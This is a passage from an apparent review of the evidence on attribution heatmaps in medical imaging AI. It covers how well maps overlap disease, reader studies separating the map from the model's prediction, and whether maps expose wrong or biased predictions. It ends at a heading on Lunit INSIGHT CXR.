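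A map can miss the disease because the classifier used something else, or because the map wrongly shows what the classifier used. An overlap score cannot distinguish these causes. If a classifier relies on chest drains, a faithful map may score close to zero against an outline of the collapsed lung. A map that highlights the shoulder when the classifier used the edge of the lung also scores close to zero. The CheXlocalize team acknowledged this ambiguity in their results.

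The first explanation is plausible for the radiographs in both studies. Arun and colleagues list several clues that lie mostly outside the radiologists' marks, including chest tubes, low lung volumes and signs of portable imaging, which suggests the patient was already in hospital. *CLARiTy* (Statheros, Wang and Klein, 2025) cites an earlier case in which Grad-CAM revealed that a network had learned to associate chest drains with pneumothorax.

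The AUPRC results therefore support the recommendation to train a localiser when a location is needed, but not the wider conclusion that attribution maps are untrustworthy as explanations. The evidence for that conclusion comes from the randomisation test, and it is much stronger against some methods than others. Neither study gives any reason to doubt trained localisers, which performed better in one and were not included in the other.

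### Muscle MRI, mammograms and other scans

Measuring overlap and faithfulness on the same maps can separate the two explanations. Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) did this for distal myopathy, a group of inherited muscle diseases, in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*. Their classifier was very accurate, with an AUROC of 0.997 on 1,371 MRI images. Its map came from an attention mechanism, a part of the network that learns how much weight to give each region.

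Only five MRI images had a reference outline. On average, 30% of the map's total weight fell inside the outline, but the share was 80% for one image and averaged 17% for the other four. On a public set of breast ultrasound images, all with outlines, the figure was 11%.

To measure faithfulness, the team ran a deletion test, comparing the classifier's confidence when they blurred the highest-ranked regions first with its confidence when they blurred the lowest-ranked first. The average difference, on a scale from −1 to 1 where higher is better, was 0.081 for ultrasound and 0.002 for muscle MRI. The MRI maps therefore had no measurable faithfulness, in addition to low overlap. But diseased muscle often looks brighter on these scans, and a bright patch stays bright after blurring, so the test may not have removed the evidence the classifier used.

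Seven radiologists outlined the same five MRI images. Between 48% and 97% of the area each one marked fell inside the senior radiologist's reference outline, compared with 30% for the attribution map. The map scored higher than five of the seven on another measure, which takes as many top-ranked pixels as the reference outline contains and calculates the fraction that fall inside it. Radiologists who mark only part of the diseased area can't score well on this measure, even if everything they mark is correct. One had 97% of the marked area inside the reference but scored only 0.25. All seven said they distrusted the model or tended to distrust it, and none agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas.

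Results on mammograms were also poor. Cerekci, Alis and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods*, trained a classifier on mammograms from 2,244 women and tested it on 748 others. In women with cancer, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside or just beside the radiologists' box in 41% of cases. The figures for two related methods, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, were 30% and 35%. Grad-CAM's figure was still 41% when the team counted only cancers that the classifier had found, so missed cancers do not explain these results.

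It is hard to judge the 41% figure without knowing how often a random point would hit. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) calculates this chance level by dividing the area that counts as a hit by the area of the breast. If a lesion and its margin fill 10% of the breast, a random point hits 10% of the time. The paper also compares the map's average value per pixel inside the lesion with the average elsewhere in the breast. If a lesion fills 2% of the breast and receives 4% of the map's total, its average is about twice that of the rest of the breast. A uniform map gets no credit on this measure, whatever the size of the lesion. Cerekci and colleagues give no chance level and did not test a localiser, so their result shows that the maps often miss but not how much better a trained localiser would have done.

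On 3D scans, the map also has to highlight the right slice. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a 3D network without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted a slice containing the lesion, and none pointed to its core. One reader rated the maps, but a second would be unlikely to reach a very different result.

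Some attribution methods do much better. *Hide-and-Seek Attribution* (2025) tested several on CT scans of cancer that had spread to the spine, using a detection score that penalises both missed and false lesions. For lesions that destroy bone, methods based on class activation maps scored between 0.43 and 0.56. Here too, a crude rule did better than the standard maps, with a simple brightness threshold scoring 0.64. The paper's new attribution method reached 0.85. These scores depend heavily on who drew the reference, since agreement between two human annotators on the same type of lesion was only 0.51.

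### Vision transformers

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let each patch draw information from all the others. Attention weights determine how much each patch contributes. A technique called attention rollout combines these weights across layers to produce a map, although Poolpol and colleagues point out that it has no theoretical justification.

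Two studies compared Grad-CAM with versions of attention rollout and reached different results on which is more faithful. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) used blood cell images and breast ultrasound scans. Grad-CAM gave more precise maps, and combining it with DINO, a method of pretraining on unlabelled images, gave the most faithful ones. *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) examined a network that outlines foot ulcers. Grad-CAM matched the wound more closely, but attention rollout did better on the faithfulness test.

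CLARiTy, a transformer designed by Statheros and colleagues to localise from image labels, produces a separate attention map for each finding and multiplies it by a mask of the relevant anatomy, such as the lungs or heart. A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with the radiologist's box is at least 0.5. CLARiTy found 30.3% of boxes, averaged over eight findings, compared with 20.1% for an earlier method at the same image resolution. For nodules it found 15.4%, while no other method in the comparison exceeded 1.3%.

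Part of CLARiTy's advantage comes from information that ordinary attribution maps lack. The team used half of the radiologists' boxes to tune the rule that turns maps into boxes, and the anatomical mask removes places where a finding is implausible. Such a mask can improve overlap even if the classifier did not rely on the disease, as could the average of radiologists' marks in the older study. Even with this information, CLARiTy missed about 70% of the boxes at that threshold.

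## Reader studies that separate the heatmap from the prediction

Even a map that often misses the disease might help a radiologist. Few studies have tested this by showing readers the map and the model's prediction separately, and most of those left out at least one combination of the two.

### Suspicious lesions on mammograms

In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022), four radiologists classified 200 breast lesions as benign or malignant. Biopsies had found 99 of them to be malignant. BI-RADS is a standard scale for grading breast findings, and category 4 means a lesion is suspicious enough for a biopsy.

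The classifier was a ResNet-50, and the heatmaps came from occlusion. Readers saw only a crop around each lesion, to simulate the output of a detector. The crop already showed where the lesion was, so the heatmap could only indicate which areas had influenced the model.

The radiologists first read all the crops unaided. Six weeks later they read them unaided again, then saw the heatmap, and finally saw the model's prediction with its certainty as a percentage. They could change their answer after seeing the heatmap and again after seeing the prediction. In the table, sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that readers called malignant, and specificity is the share of benign lesions that they called benign.

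| What the reader had seen | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop only | 75.5% | 74.8% | 75.0% |
| Crop and heatmap | 76.3% | 76.7% | 75.3% |
| Crop, heatmap, prediction and certainty | 79.3% | 76.2% | 77.8% |

The 0.3-point gain with the heatmap alone was not significant (p = 0.839), but the 2.8-point gain with everything shown was (p = 0.045). When radiologists changed an answer because of the heatmap alone, the new answer was wrong 55% of the time, compared with 37% for other changes.

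However, the figures for the heatmap step are inconsistent. With 99 malignant and 101 benign lesions, a sensitivity of 76.3% and a specificity of 76.7% give an accuracy of 76.5%, not the reported 75.3%. Accuracy should also have fallen if more than half of the changes were wrong, because every change in a two-way choice either corrects an error or creates one. Averaging percentages across four readers might explain the second discrepancy but not the first. If 76.5% is correct, the heatmap step accounted for about half of the total gain.

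The title attributes the improvement to "transparency and interpretability measures", but the step that produced the significant result also showed readers the model's prediction for the first time. No reader saw the prediction without the heatmap, so the study cannot show whether the prediction alone would have raised accuracy to 77.8%, or whether the heatmap helped readers decide when to trust the prediction.

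The radiologists' accounts suggest that the heatmap may have influenced their answers. They reported revising an answer when the model's certainty was 70 to 80% and the heatmap looked plausible, and three of the four found the heatmap useful for checking the algorithm's quality. At first they found it unintuitive because it mostly highlighted the border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue, while they looked for features such as asymmetry and distortion.

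The fixed order is another problem, as Jungmann and colleagues acknowledge. A radiologist who knew the prediction was coming next had good reason to wait for it before changing anything, which would make the heatmap look less useful than it was.

The team had the radiologists read the same crops twice without help to measure how much their answers shifted anyway, a step worth copying. Agreement between the two readings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.31 to 0.60. If readers called about half the lesions malignant each time, they changed roughly 20 to 35% of their answers with no AI involved. With the AI's help, they each changed an average of about 21 answers out of 400 across both steps. In a study that compares one unaided reading with one later, assisted reading, this ordinary inconsistency could easily look like an effect of the AI.

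### Bone radiographs, with the heatmap first

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* also showed the heatmap before the prediction, to 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. In an online survey, they looked for abnormalities on radiographs of the arm and hand. Each participant received three examinations at random from a set of 21.

The methods section first describes a binary saliency map by Kumar and colleagues, in which white marks the strongest regions, and later identifies the overlay on the test images as Grad-CAM. The classifier was a ResNet-152, a design that normally ends in average pooling and one linear layer. If the maps were Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, they should therefore have avoided the averaging flaw, though they still would not have shown negative evidence.

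On these images, the model was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations (57.1%), no better than calling every examination normal. The study is therefore a poor guide to good software, but the model's nine errors make it useful for studying wrong predictions.

Participants judged each image, saw its heatmap and judged it again. After the last image in the examination, they saw the model's yes-or-no diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage, then gave a final answer.

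| Examinations | No AI | After heatmap | After diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI correct | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI incorrect | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |
| No abnormality | 47.8% | 48.6% | 53.4% |

Heatmaps from correct predictions did not improve participants' accuracy, which rose only after they saw the prediction itself. When the model was wrong, most of the drop in accuracy occurred after participants saw the heatmap but before they saw the wrong diagnosis. On examinations with an abnormality, the drop after the heatmap was statistically significant (p = 0.015).

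Students reported changing their minds after 23.5% of heatmaps, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers. Students' overall accuracy fell from 49.9% to 45.6%, while the qualified group's hardly changed, from 57.4% to 57.5%. The discussion section overstates these results when it describes a loss of accuracy after the heatmap on all occasions. Qualified radiographers improved slightly after the heatmap when the AI was correct, from 50.5% to 52.6%.

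The rise in accuracy after the diagnosis may not be due to the AI. Participants saw heatmaps one image at a time but received the diagnosis only after they had seen every view of the bone. A fracture may be invisible in one view and obvious in another, so accuracy could have improved at this point without any AI. Just before revealing the diagnosis, the survey showed all the images again and asked for an answer. That answer would have separated the effect of seeing every view from the effect of the diagnosis, but the team left it out of the analysis.

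Viewing conditions were also far from clinical, with 42.6% of participants using a mobile phone. This may help explain why accuracy was so low throughout, but not why the heatmap and the diagnosis had different effects, since the same people used the same screens for both.

### Brain tumours, with the prediction first

Clinicians normally see the score and the map together, so it is more useful to ask what the map adds when they already have the score. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, tested this with 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of whom were still in training. The surgeons decided from MRI scans whether a glioma, a type of brain tumour, was a glioblastoma (grade IV) or lower-grade (grade II or III).

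The team chose its attribution method more carefully than most. They compared 16 methods on how faithfully each reflected the model's decision process and picked SmoothGrad, which did best. An arbitrary choice of method is therefore less likely to explain disappointing results, although even the best of the 16 may not be very faithful.

Each surgeon received 25 scans in random order and graded each one three times, first unaided, then after seeing the model's prediction, and finally after also seeing the SmoothGrad map. The model was right on 22 of the 25. Average accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map added. The first increase was significant (p = 0.002), but the second was not (p = 0.35).

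These averages give equal weight to every surgeon, including six who dropped out early, three of them after two scans. Weighting all 759 decisions equally instead gives 82.5%, 86.2% and 86.8%. Either way, the prediction accounts for most of the gain.

After seeing the prediction, surgeons changed 44 answers, always to match the model, and 36 of the changes were correct. This left 105 wrong answers. After then seeing the heatmap, surgeons corrected nine of these but also changed four right answers to wrong ones.

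In 47 of the 105 wrong answers, the surgeon and the model had made the same mistake. The map led surgeons to correct only three of these, while two surgeons who had resisted a wrong prediction accepted it after seeing the map. The numbers are small, but they provide little evidence that the map helped surgeons recognise the model's errors. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the maps' lack of explicit reasons or descriptions of clinical features that a surgeon could use to question a prediction.

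On average, surgeons rated the match between the highlighted areas and their own clinical judgement at 6.1 out of 10, so they did not dismiss the maps as obviously wrong. They were more likely to want an explanation when they disagreed with the model, which is when an explanation ought to be most useful.

The fixed order could again have hidden some benefit of the map. Surgeons had already answered twice when they saw it, and people may be reluctant to change an answer at that point. But because the map came last in this study, surgeons had no reason to put off a change while waiting for better information.

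In 2019, an earlier study by Google researchers reached a similar result with a different method, integrated gradients. They tested it with doctors who were grading diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from photographs of the eye. Jin and colleagues cite work on heatmaps for this disease as agreeing with their own finding that the prediction improved doctors' accuracy and the heatmap did not improve it further.

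### Spinal fractures and two readings of one experiment

The evidence from orthopaedists is harder to interpret because two papers describe the same experiment differently. In *Color Shadows 2*, Natali, Famiglini and colleagues (2023) tested activation maps with readers looking for fractures in the chest and lower back on spinal X-rays. Their abstract reports that this support had a "clear and positive impact on diagnostic performance". In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment as a crossover study of 16 orthopaedists in which adding colour-coded maps to AI predictions did not improve accuracy.

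Both descriptions could be right. If the abstract compares readers who had both the prediction and the map with readers who had neither, the benefit may come entirely from the prediction. The abstract is unclear about which comparison it reports, so the study is weak evidence for either side.

According to a footnote in the paper, the analysis does not distinguish between the kinds of explanation that readers saw, so the effects of useful and misleading maps could have cancelled out. Members of the same group, Famiglini, Campagner and Cabitza (2024), later compared different ways of generating and colouring activation maps. Even if a study finds no benefit from one map, a different map or colour scheme might do better.

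### A rise to 99.9% on lung CT

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive result in favour of heatmaps. Three radiologists classified 912 CT images as cancer or not, first without help and then with Grad-CAM maps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, which is a drop from about 30 errors to one, and their reading time fell by about 25%.

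The design allows several other explanations for this improvement. The radiologists read the same images twice, always without the map first. Nady and colleagues describe no waiting period between the readings to let memories fade, and no comparison group that read the images twice without maps. People usually read a familiar image faster the second time, and may notice something they missed before. Jungmann and colleagues' repeat readings show how many answers can change without any AI.

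The 912 images also came from only 24 patients, 38 from each, and all of a patient's images had the same label. One patient accounts for 4.2% of the images, more than the 3.2-point improvement. A radiologist who misjudged 30 images from one patient in the first reading and recognised that patient's cancer in the second would show nearly the entire gain. The result depends on how the 30 errors were spread across patients, so a proper analysis would have to treat images from the same patient as related.

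The study also had no prediction-only condition. The model classified 99.5% of these images correctly, so its answer alone could have brought the radiologists close to 99.9%. The software displayed each scan beside its heatmap, and if readers could infer the model's answer from the map, they had a nearly perfect prediction as well as a map. The radiologists also had to judge whether each map covered the tumour, missed anything suspicious or highlighted something irrelevant, which could by itself have made them look more carefully.

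The maps may still have directed radiologists to tumours they had overlooked. They matched the disease unusually well, with the highest point falling inside the lesion in 91% of cases. But this study cannot separate any benefit from the maps from the effects of a second look at the same 24 patients.

A skin cancer study provides better evidence that explanations can help. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% when an explanation accompanied it (p = 0.013). Both conditions included the prediction, so it cannot account for the difference. Individually, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

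This gain is larger than the one the neurosurgeons got from SmoothGrad, and this study had twice as many readers. It is evidence that explanations can help readers more than a prediction alone. It is weaker evidence about attribution maps in radiology, because the benefit came from the explanation as a whole, which the team designed to resemble a dermatologist's own reasoning.

### The map with and without the score

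A complete experiment would have four conditions: no AI, the map alone, the prediction alone, and both. Four studies below report accuracy for each step, but none of them includes all four conditions.

| Study | No AI | Map alone | Prediction alone | Map and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jungmann and colleagues | 75.0% | 75.3% | not tested | 77.8% |
| *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* | 52.2% | 52.8% | not tested | 60.6% |
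| Jin and colleagues | 82.5% | not tested | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Nady and colleagues | 96.7% | 99.9% | not tested | not tested |

The first two columns show how much a map helps a reader who doesn't see the score. There is good reason to expect little benefit, because a rescaled map can look the same whether the score is low or high. A reader who sees only the map has to guess whether the model classified the image as normal, and readers seem to have guessed badly on the bone radiographs.

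The poor results for attribution maps alone do not carry over to output overlays, because a localiser's box or outline is itself a prediction.

Comparing the last two columns shows how much the map helps a reader who already has the score, and only Jin and colleagues reported results for both. The mammography and bone studies can't supply this comparison, because the difference between their second and fourth columns measures the benefit of adding a prediction to a map, which may not equal the benefit of the prediction alone. If a plausible map makes readers more willing to accept a prediction, as Jungmann and colleagues' radiologists reported, the benefit of each depends on whether the reader also has the other.

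Using separate groups of readers would avoid most of the problems with order. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, which tested the diagnosis of genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Every participant first classified each of 18 photographs unaided. On the second look, one group saw the model's prediction, and the other saw the prediction with saliency maps and a measure of how relevant each facial region was. Both groups looked twice, so the second look alone could not favour the group with maps. However, that group also received an extra tutorial and the regional measure, so the comparison tests the combined effect of all three additions rather than the maps alone.

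For radiology, the neurosurgeon study remains the most direct of these tests of a map's added value, and its estimate is 0.8 percentage points. The team had calculated from a pilot that they needed 13 participants to detect the effect of the prediction, not the smaller effect of the map. A benefit of a point or two from the map could easily have gone undetected. The team probably would have detected a benefit as large as the prediction's own 5.2 points, because the same 35 surgeons were enough to detect the prediction's effect.

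## Whether an attribution map reveals a wrong prediction

A map that barely changes average accuracy could still be worth displaying if it exposed wrong predictions. A clinician who sees that a pneumonia score was based on the patient's collarbones can ignore the score. US regulators have encouraged explanations partly for this purpose, while critics argue that explanations falsely reassure clinicians.

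A randomised trial tested whether clinicians act on maps that were meant to look wrong. Chapagai and colleagues studied whether wrong predictions actually have odd-looking maps, and their study involved no clinicians.

### A trial with deliberately biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) surveyed hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states online. They randomised 231 to see AI predictions alone and 226 to see predictions with attribution maps. Each clinician read nine vignettes, short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure that included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest radiograph. For each patient, clinicians judged separately whether each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was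 a cause.

The first two vignettes had no AI and served as the baseline. Six more included AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. According to the medical news outlet The Hospitalist, the last vignette included advice from a hypothetical colleague instead.

According to the trial's registry record, which the website Syfrah reproduces, the AI gave each diagnosis a score from 0 to 100, and the team built three biased versions of it. One gave a high pneumonia score to every patient aged 80 or over, another gave a high heart failure score to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third gave a high COPD score whenever the team had applied a particular filter to the radiograph. Each clinician saw only one of these biased versions, and the scores for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model. Nobody told the clinicians which model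 they were seeing.

The Grad-CAM heatmaps appeared only for scores above 50. This rule avoids the red patch that rescaling can produce even when the score is very low. It also means that no map appeared when the model missed a diagnosis, so the maps could reveal false alarms but not misses.

| What clinicians saw | Change from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
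| Standard prediction | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard prediction and map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased prediction | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased prediction and map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The prediction and the map together raised accuracy by 4.4 points. The prediction alone raised it by 2.9 points, which leaves 1.5 for the map, but the intervals for the two gains overlap so much that this difference could easily be chance. The 1.5-point estimate is close to the 0.8 points in the neurosurgeon study. It compares separate groups of readers, so a fixed order of prediction and map cannot explain it.

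With the biased model, seeing the map helped clinicians regain 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy they had lost (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2; the table's figures differ by 2.2 because of rounding). Even with the maps, they were clearly much less accurate than with no AI. But the interval is consistent with the maps having undone more than half of the harm, or having added to it. The paper's conclusion that the explanations did not mitigate the harm is therefore somewhat stronger than its data support.

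The trial also gives little support to the fear that maps falsely reassure clinicians. With the biased model, clinicians who saw maps did slightly better than those who didn't. They should have done worse if maps had made them trust every prediction more.

The estimates suggest that AI without maps would lower average accuracy once about 20% of its cases resembled the biased ones, and that maps would raise this threshold to about 33%. The uncertainty around both figures is large.

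### What participants had to notice

For the pneumonia version, the team trained a model to predict age and presented its output as a pneumonia score. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of this model's maps, which highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, probably because bone density falls with age. The standard model's map of a patient who did have pneumonia showed a bright area over one lung.

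Co-author Michael Sjoding explained in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) that the biased heart failure model's map highlighted body fat. The COPD model's bias was harder to detect because a filter alters the whole radiograph, not one area of it. A participant could at most notice that the coloured area had nothing to do with COPD.

These attribution maps were generated from real models that had learned the wrong thing. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered the errors obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the predictions.

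Yet even an obvious map requires several steps of reasoning. The clinician has to read the colours as the model's evidence and not as a mark of disease, recognise that collarbones are irrelevant to pneumonia, blame the model when a poor heatmap would be an equally natural explanation, and return to an unaided judgement. Nearly 67% of participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, according to the news site Healthcare Dive, so many had no reason to begin this reasoning. Accuracy fell mainly through a loss of specificity, as clinicians diagnosed diseases that patients did not have. This is the error expected from models biased towards high scores.

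More training with the maps might have changed the result, as the team acknowledges, and so might an explanation in words. The participants were younger than average and treated imaginary patients on a website. They were clinicians who decide on treatment rather than radiologists, who might have reacted more strongly to a pneumonia map centred on the collarbones.

In other respects, the trial made the task easier than it would be in a hospital, because real shortcuts are rarely so complete. In earlier work, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) showed in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* that networks can infer patient characteristics from a radiograph. In one hospital's patients, the AUROC was 0.96 for sex, 0.91 for a body mass index of 30 or more, and 0.72 for being 63 or older. For age, it reached 0.90 and 0.95 in two larger public collections. A network could also identify which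 of two smoothing filters the team had applied, with an AUROC of up to 0.98.

The team then trained heart failure classifiers on data in which the disease coincided perfectly with one such attribute, and tested them on patients for whom the link did not hold. When the attribute was sex, the AUROC for heart failure was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for a classifier trained on balanced data. Because 0.66 is better than chance, the network had probably learned something about the disease as well as sex. A map of such a network could highlight the heart along with irrelevant tissue, and few readers would suspect a problem. Some shortcuts also overlap the organ being examined. Grad-CAM maps for the sex classifier highlighted breast tissue, which overlaps the lungs on a frontal radiograph.

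An attribution map may not reveal a shortcut even to someone who knows to look for it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested three classes of explanation method on networks that relied on misleading signals in their training images. Even when the researchers checked for a specific signal, the methods revealed the network's reliance on it only some of the time.

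### Anatomical enrichment

Clinicians can use an odd map to catch a wrong prediction only if wrong predictions produce odd maps. Chapagai and colleagues tested this with their DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, both trained only on NIH radiographs. They used 25,554 test radiographs from three sites: the NIH, Stanford Hospital (CheXpert) and two hospitals in Hanoi (the VinDr-CXR collection). Each network made one decision per finding on each radiograph, with 12 findings at the NIH and in Hanoi and eight at Stanford, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network.

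A network flags a finding when its score for that finding exceeds a threshold the team tuned on NIH data. Between 47% and 66% of flags were false positives, depending on the network and the site, so there were many errors to detect.

It is not possible to check a false positive's map against a radiologist's box, because there is no disease to draw a box around. The team needed a measure of plausibility that works without one, and used anatomical enrichment:

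E = (share of the map's total that falls inside the thoracic region) ÷ (share of the image that the region covers)

Software outlines the lungs and heart, and the team defines the thoracic region by drawing a convex shape around them with a small margin. E is the fraction of the map's total inside this region divided by the fraction of the image the region covers. If the region contains 80% of the map's total and covers 50% of the image, E = 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A uniform map scores 1, and a map entirely outside the region scores 0. Dividing by the area covered is necessary because hospitals frame the chest differently, and a tighter crop would otherwise raise the score of an unchanged map.

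The DenseNet's median value was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site for both correct and wrong flags, and fewer than 3% of its flags had a value below 1. The transformer's Grad-CAM maps were much closer to uniform, with medians from 0.98 to 1.21.

Enrichment is a coarse measure because a high value means that the evidence lies in the chest, but not necessarily on the disease. The thoracic region includes the spine and many of the ribs, so a map from a model that detects age could score quite well.

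When disease was present, the maps often missed it. The DenseNet's hit rate on the Stanford benchmark was 0.575, compared with 0.888 for radiologists. Across all annotated findings, its hit rate was 0.487 at the NIH and 0.327 in Hanoi. The rate was 0.964 for an enlarged heart at the NIH but 0.053 for pleural thickening, a thin band at the edge of the lung, in Hanoi.

### Plausibility against confidence

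The obvious rival to a map is the model's own confidence, which costs nothing to compute. Chapagai and colleagues measured it by the decision margin, the distance between the score p and the threshold t:

m = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(t/(1 − t))

With a threshold of 0.20, a score of 0.21 gives a margin of 0.06 and a score of 0.50 gives a margin of 1.39. Both scores produce a flag, but 0.21 is barely above the threshold.

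The table gives an AUROC for error detection, which is the probability that a random correct flag has a higher value than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column shows what enrichment added to a detector that already used the margin and the agreement between the scores for the radiograph and its mirror image.

| Network and site | Enrichment alone | Margin alone | Change from adding enrichment |
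|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.524 | 0.660 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.536 | 0.656 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.681 | +0.002 |

The confidence intervals exclude any gain above 0.011, so enrichment would help the detector correctly rank at most 11 more of every 1,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong flag. This limit applies to a detector tuned at the training hospital and then used elsewhere, which is how a hospital would receive one from a manufacturer.

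The margin is only a modestly useful guide to whether a flag is wrong. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment was worse than keeping every flag.

A defect in Grad-CAM is unlikely to explain these results. The Grad-CAM maps passed the weight-randomisation test, and the team repeated the analysis on smaller samples with two other attribution methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME hides patches of the image and fits a simple model to the changes in the score, while SHAP compares the image with a set of background radiographs. Neither method separated correct from wrong flags well, with values between 0.41 and 0.60 across both networks and all sites.

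Maps did carry information about missed findings. For the DenseNet, diseases that scored below the threshold had more concentrated maps than findings that were truly absent. In these near misses, the network had detected some evidence of the disease, but not enough to reach the threshold. The margin already captured most of this information, since a near miss scores close to the threshold. When the team refitted the detector with labelled cases from each hospital, enrichment raised the AUROC for missed findings by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of network and outside site. But a display that shows maps only for positive predictions, like the one in Jabbour's trial, would never show readers the maps for missed findings.

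### Why a confident false positive looks plausible

A confident false positive requires strong evidence for the finding somewhere in the image. This follows in the DenseNet because the score is the average of the map's cells plus a constant. The network has learned patterns that usually occur in the chest, so this evidence will usually be in the chest too.

Suppose a blood vessel seen end-on looks like a small nodule. The network gives a high nodule score because of the round shadow, and the map highlights that shadow. The highlighted spot is in the lung and resembles a nodule. The map correctly locates the evidence for the score, but because it shows only locations, it cannot show that the network misclassified a vessel as a nodule.

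However, the map does contain information that the score does not, since enrichment depends on where the evidence is and the margin on how much there is, and the two were almost uncorrelated among flags. But the location of the evidence had little to do with whether a flag was correct, so enrichment added little information about errors.

A radiologist can see more in the same map than enrichment measures, and might recognise the vessel. Chapagai and colleagues ran no reader study, so their results leave this possibility open. They do show that a prediction is no more trustworthy when its map falls on the chest.

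### The reversal between hospitals

That rule of thumb can even be backwards. At the NIH, among DenseNet flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the detector tuned there gave enrichment a small negative weight (−0.071). In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often correct, and refitting the detector on local cases gave a positive weight (+0.348). Before refitting, the NIH detector lowered the scores of these flags when it should have raised them, which explains the loss of 0.023 in the table. Refitting corrected the direction, but enrichment still did not significantly improve results for flags.

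Much of the reversal probably comes from the different mix of findings at the two sites. When the team looked at one finding at a time, enrichment was close to chance at both. Enlarged hearts had the most concentrated maps of the ten findings compared, and they made up about 3% of the DenseNet's flags at the NIH but 15% in Hanoi. If flags for an enlarged heart are correct more often than most, their larger share in Hanoi would make concentrated maps look more trustworthy overall, even though the maps don't distinguish correct enlarged-heart flags from wrong ones.

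Differences in labeling may also have contributed. The NIH labels came from radiology reports, so some of the "false positives" are probably real findings that the reports left out and the maps correctly marked. In the Hanoi data, five radiologists agreed on each label. Whatever the cause, a hospital can't know in advance whether the relation will be positive or negative.

Maps also don't help with a more basic failure at Stanford, where the DenseNet, using the NIH threshold, detected 0.8% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs), down from 42.4% at the NIH. It still did fairly well at ranking patients with oedema above those without. Adjusting the threshold on local cases would address the failure directly, and Chapagai and colleagues recommend using labelled cases for that instead of for checking maps.

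### What a better error signal would achieve

Even a nearly perfect error detector might not undo the harm of wrong predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 259 clinicians, without showing them attribution maps, in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). They used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and told clinicians that the model was deferring to them.

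On the decisions the AI would mostly have got wrong, clinicians chose the correct treatment 62% of the time with no AI, 50% when they saw the predictions, and 55% when the software withheld them. Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to the rate seen without AI. But clinicians then failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI. Some may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it was not such a sign.

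The extra missed treatments occurred mainly among clinicians who had never used such tools, although the team did not formally test that difference. A warning based on a map would have the same problem and would also be wrong far more often than this one.

None of these experiments included an output overlay, so they do not show whether a detector's box would fail similarly. A clinician can check a box against the tissue it marks, which could make a false alarm easier to reject. But a detector that mistakes a vessel for a nodule will draw its box around the vessel, and the box may look as convincing as an attribution map.

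## Lunit INSIGHT CXR: a heatmap that produces the score

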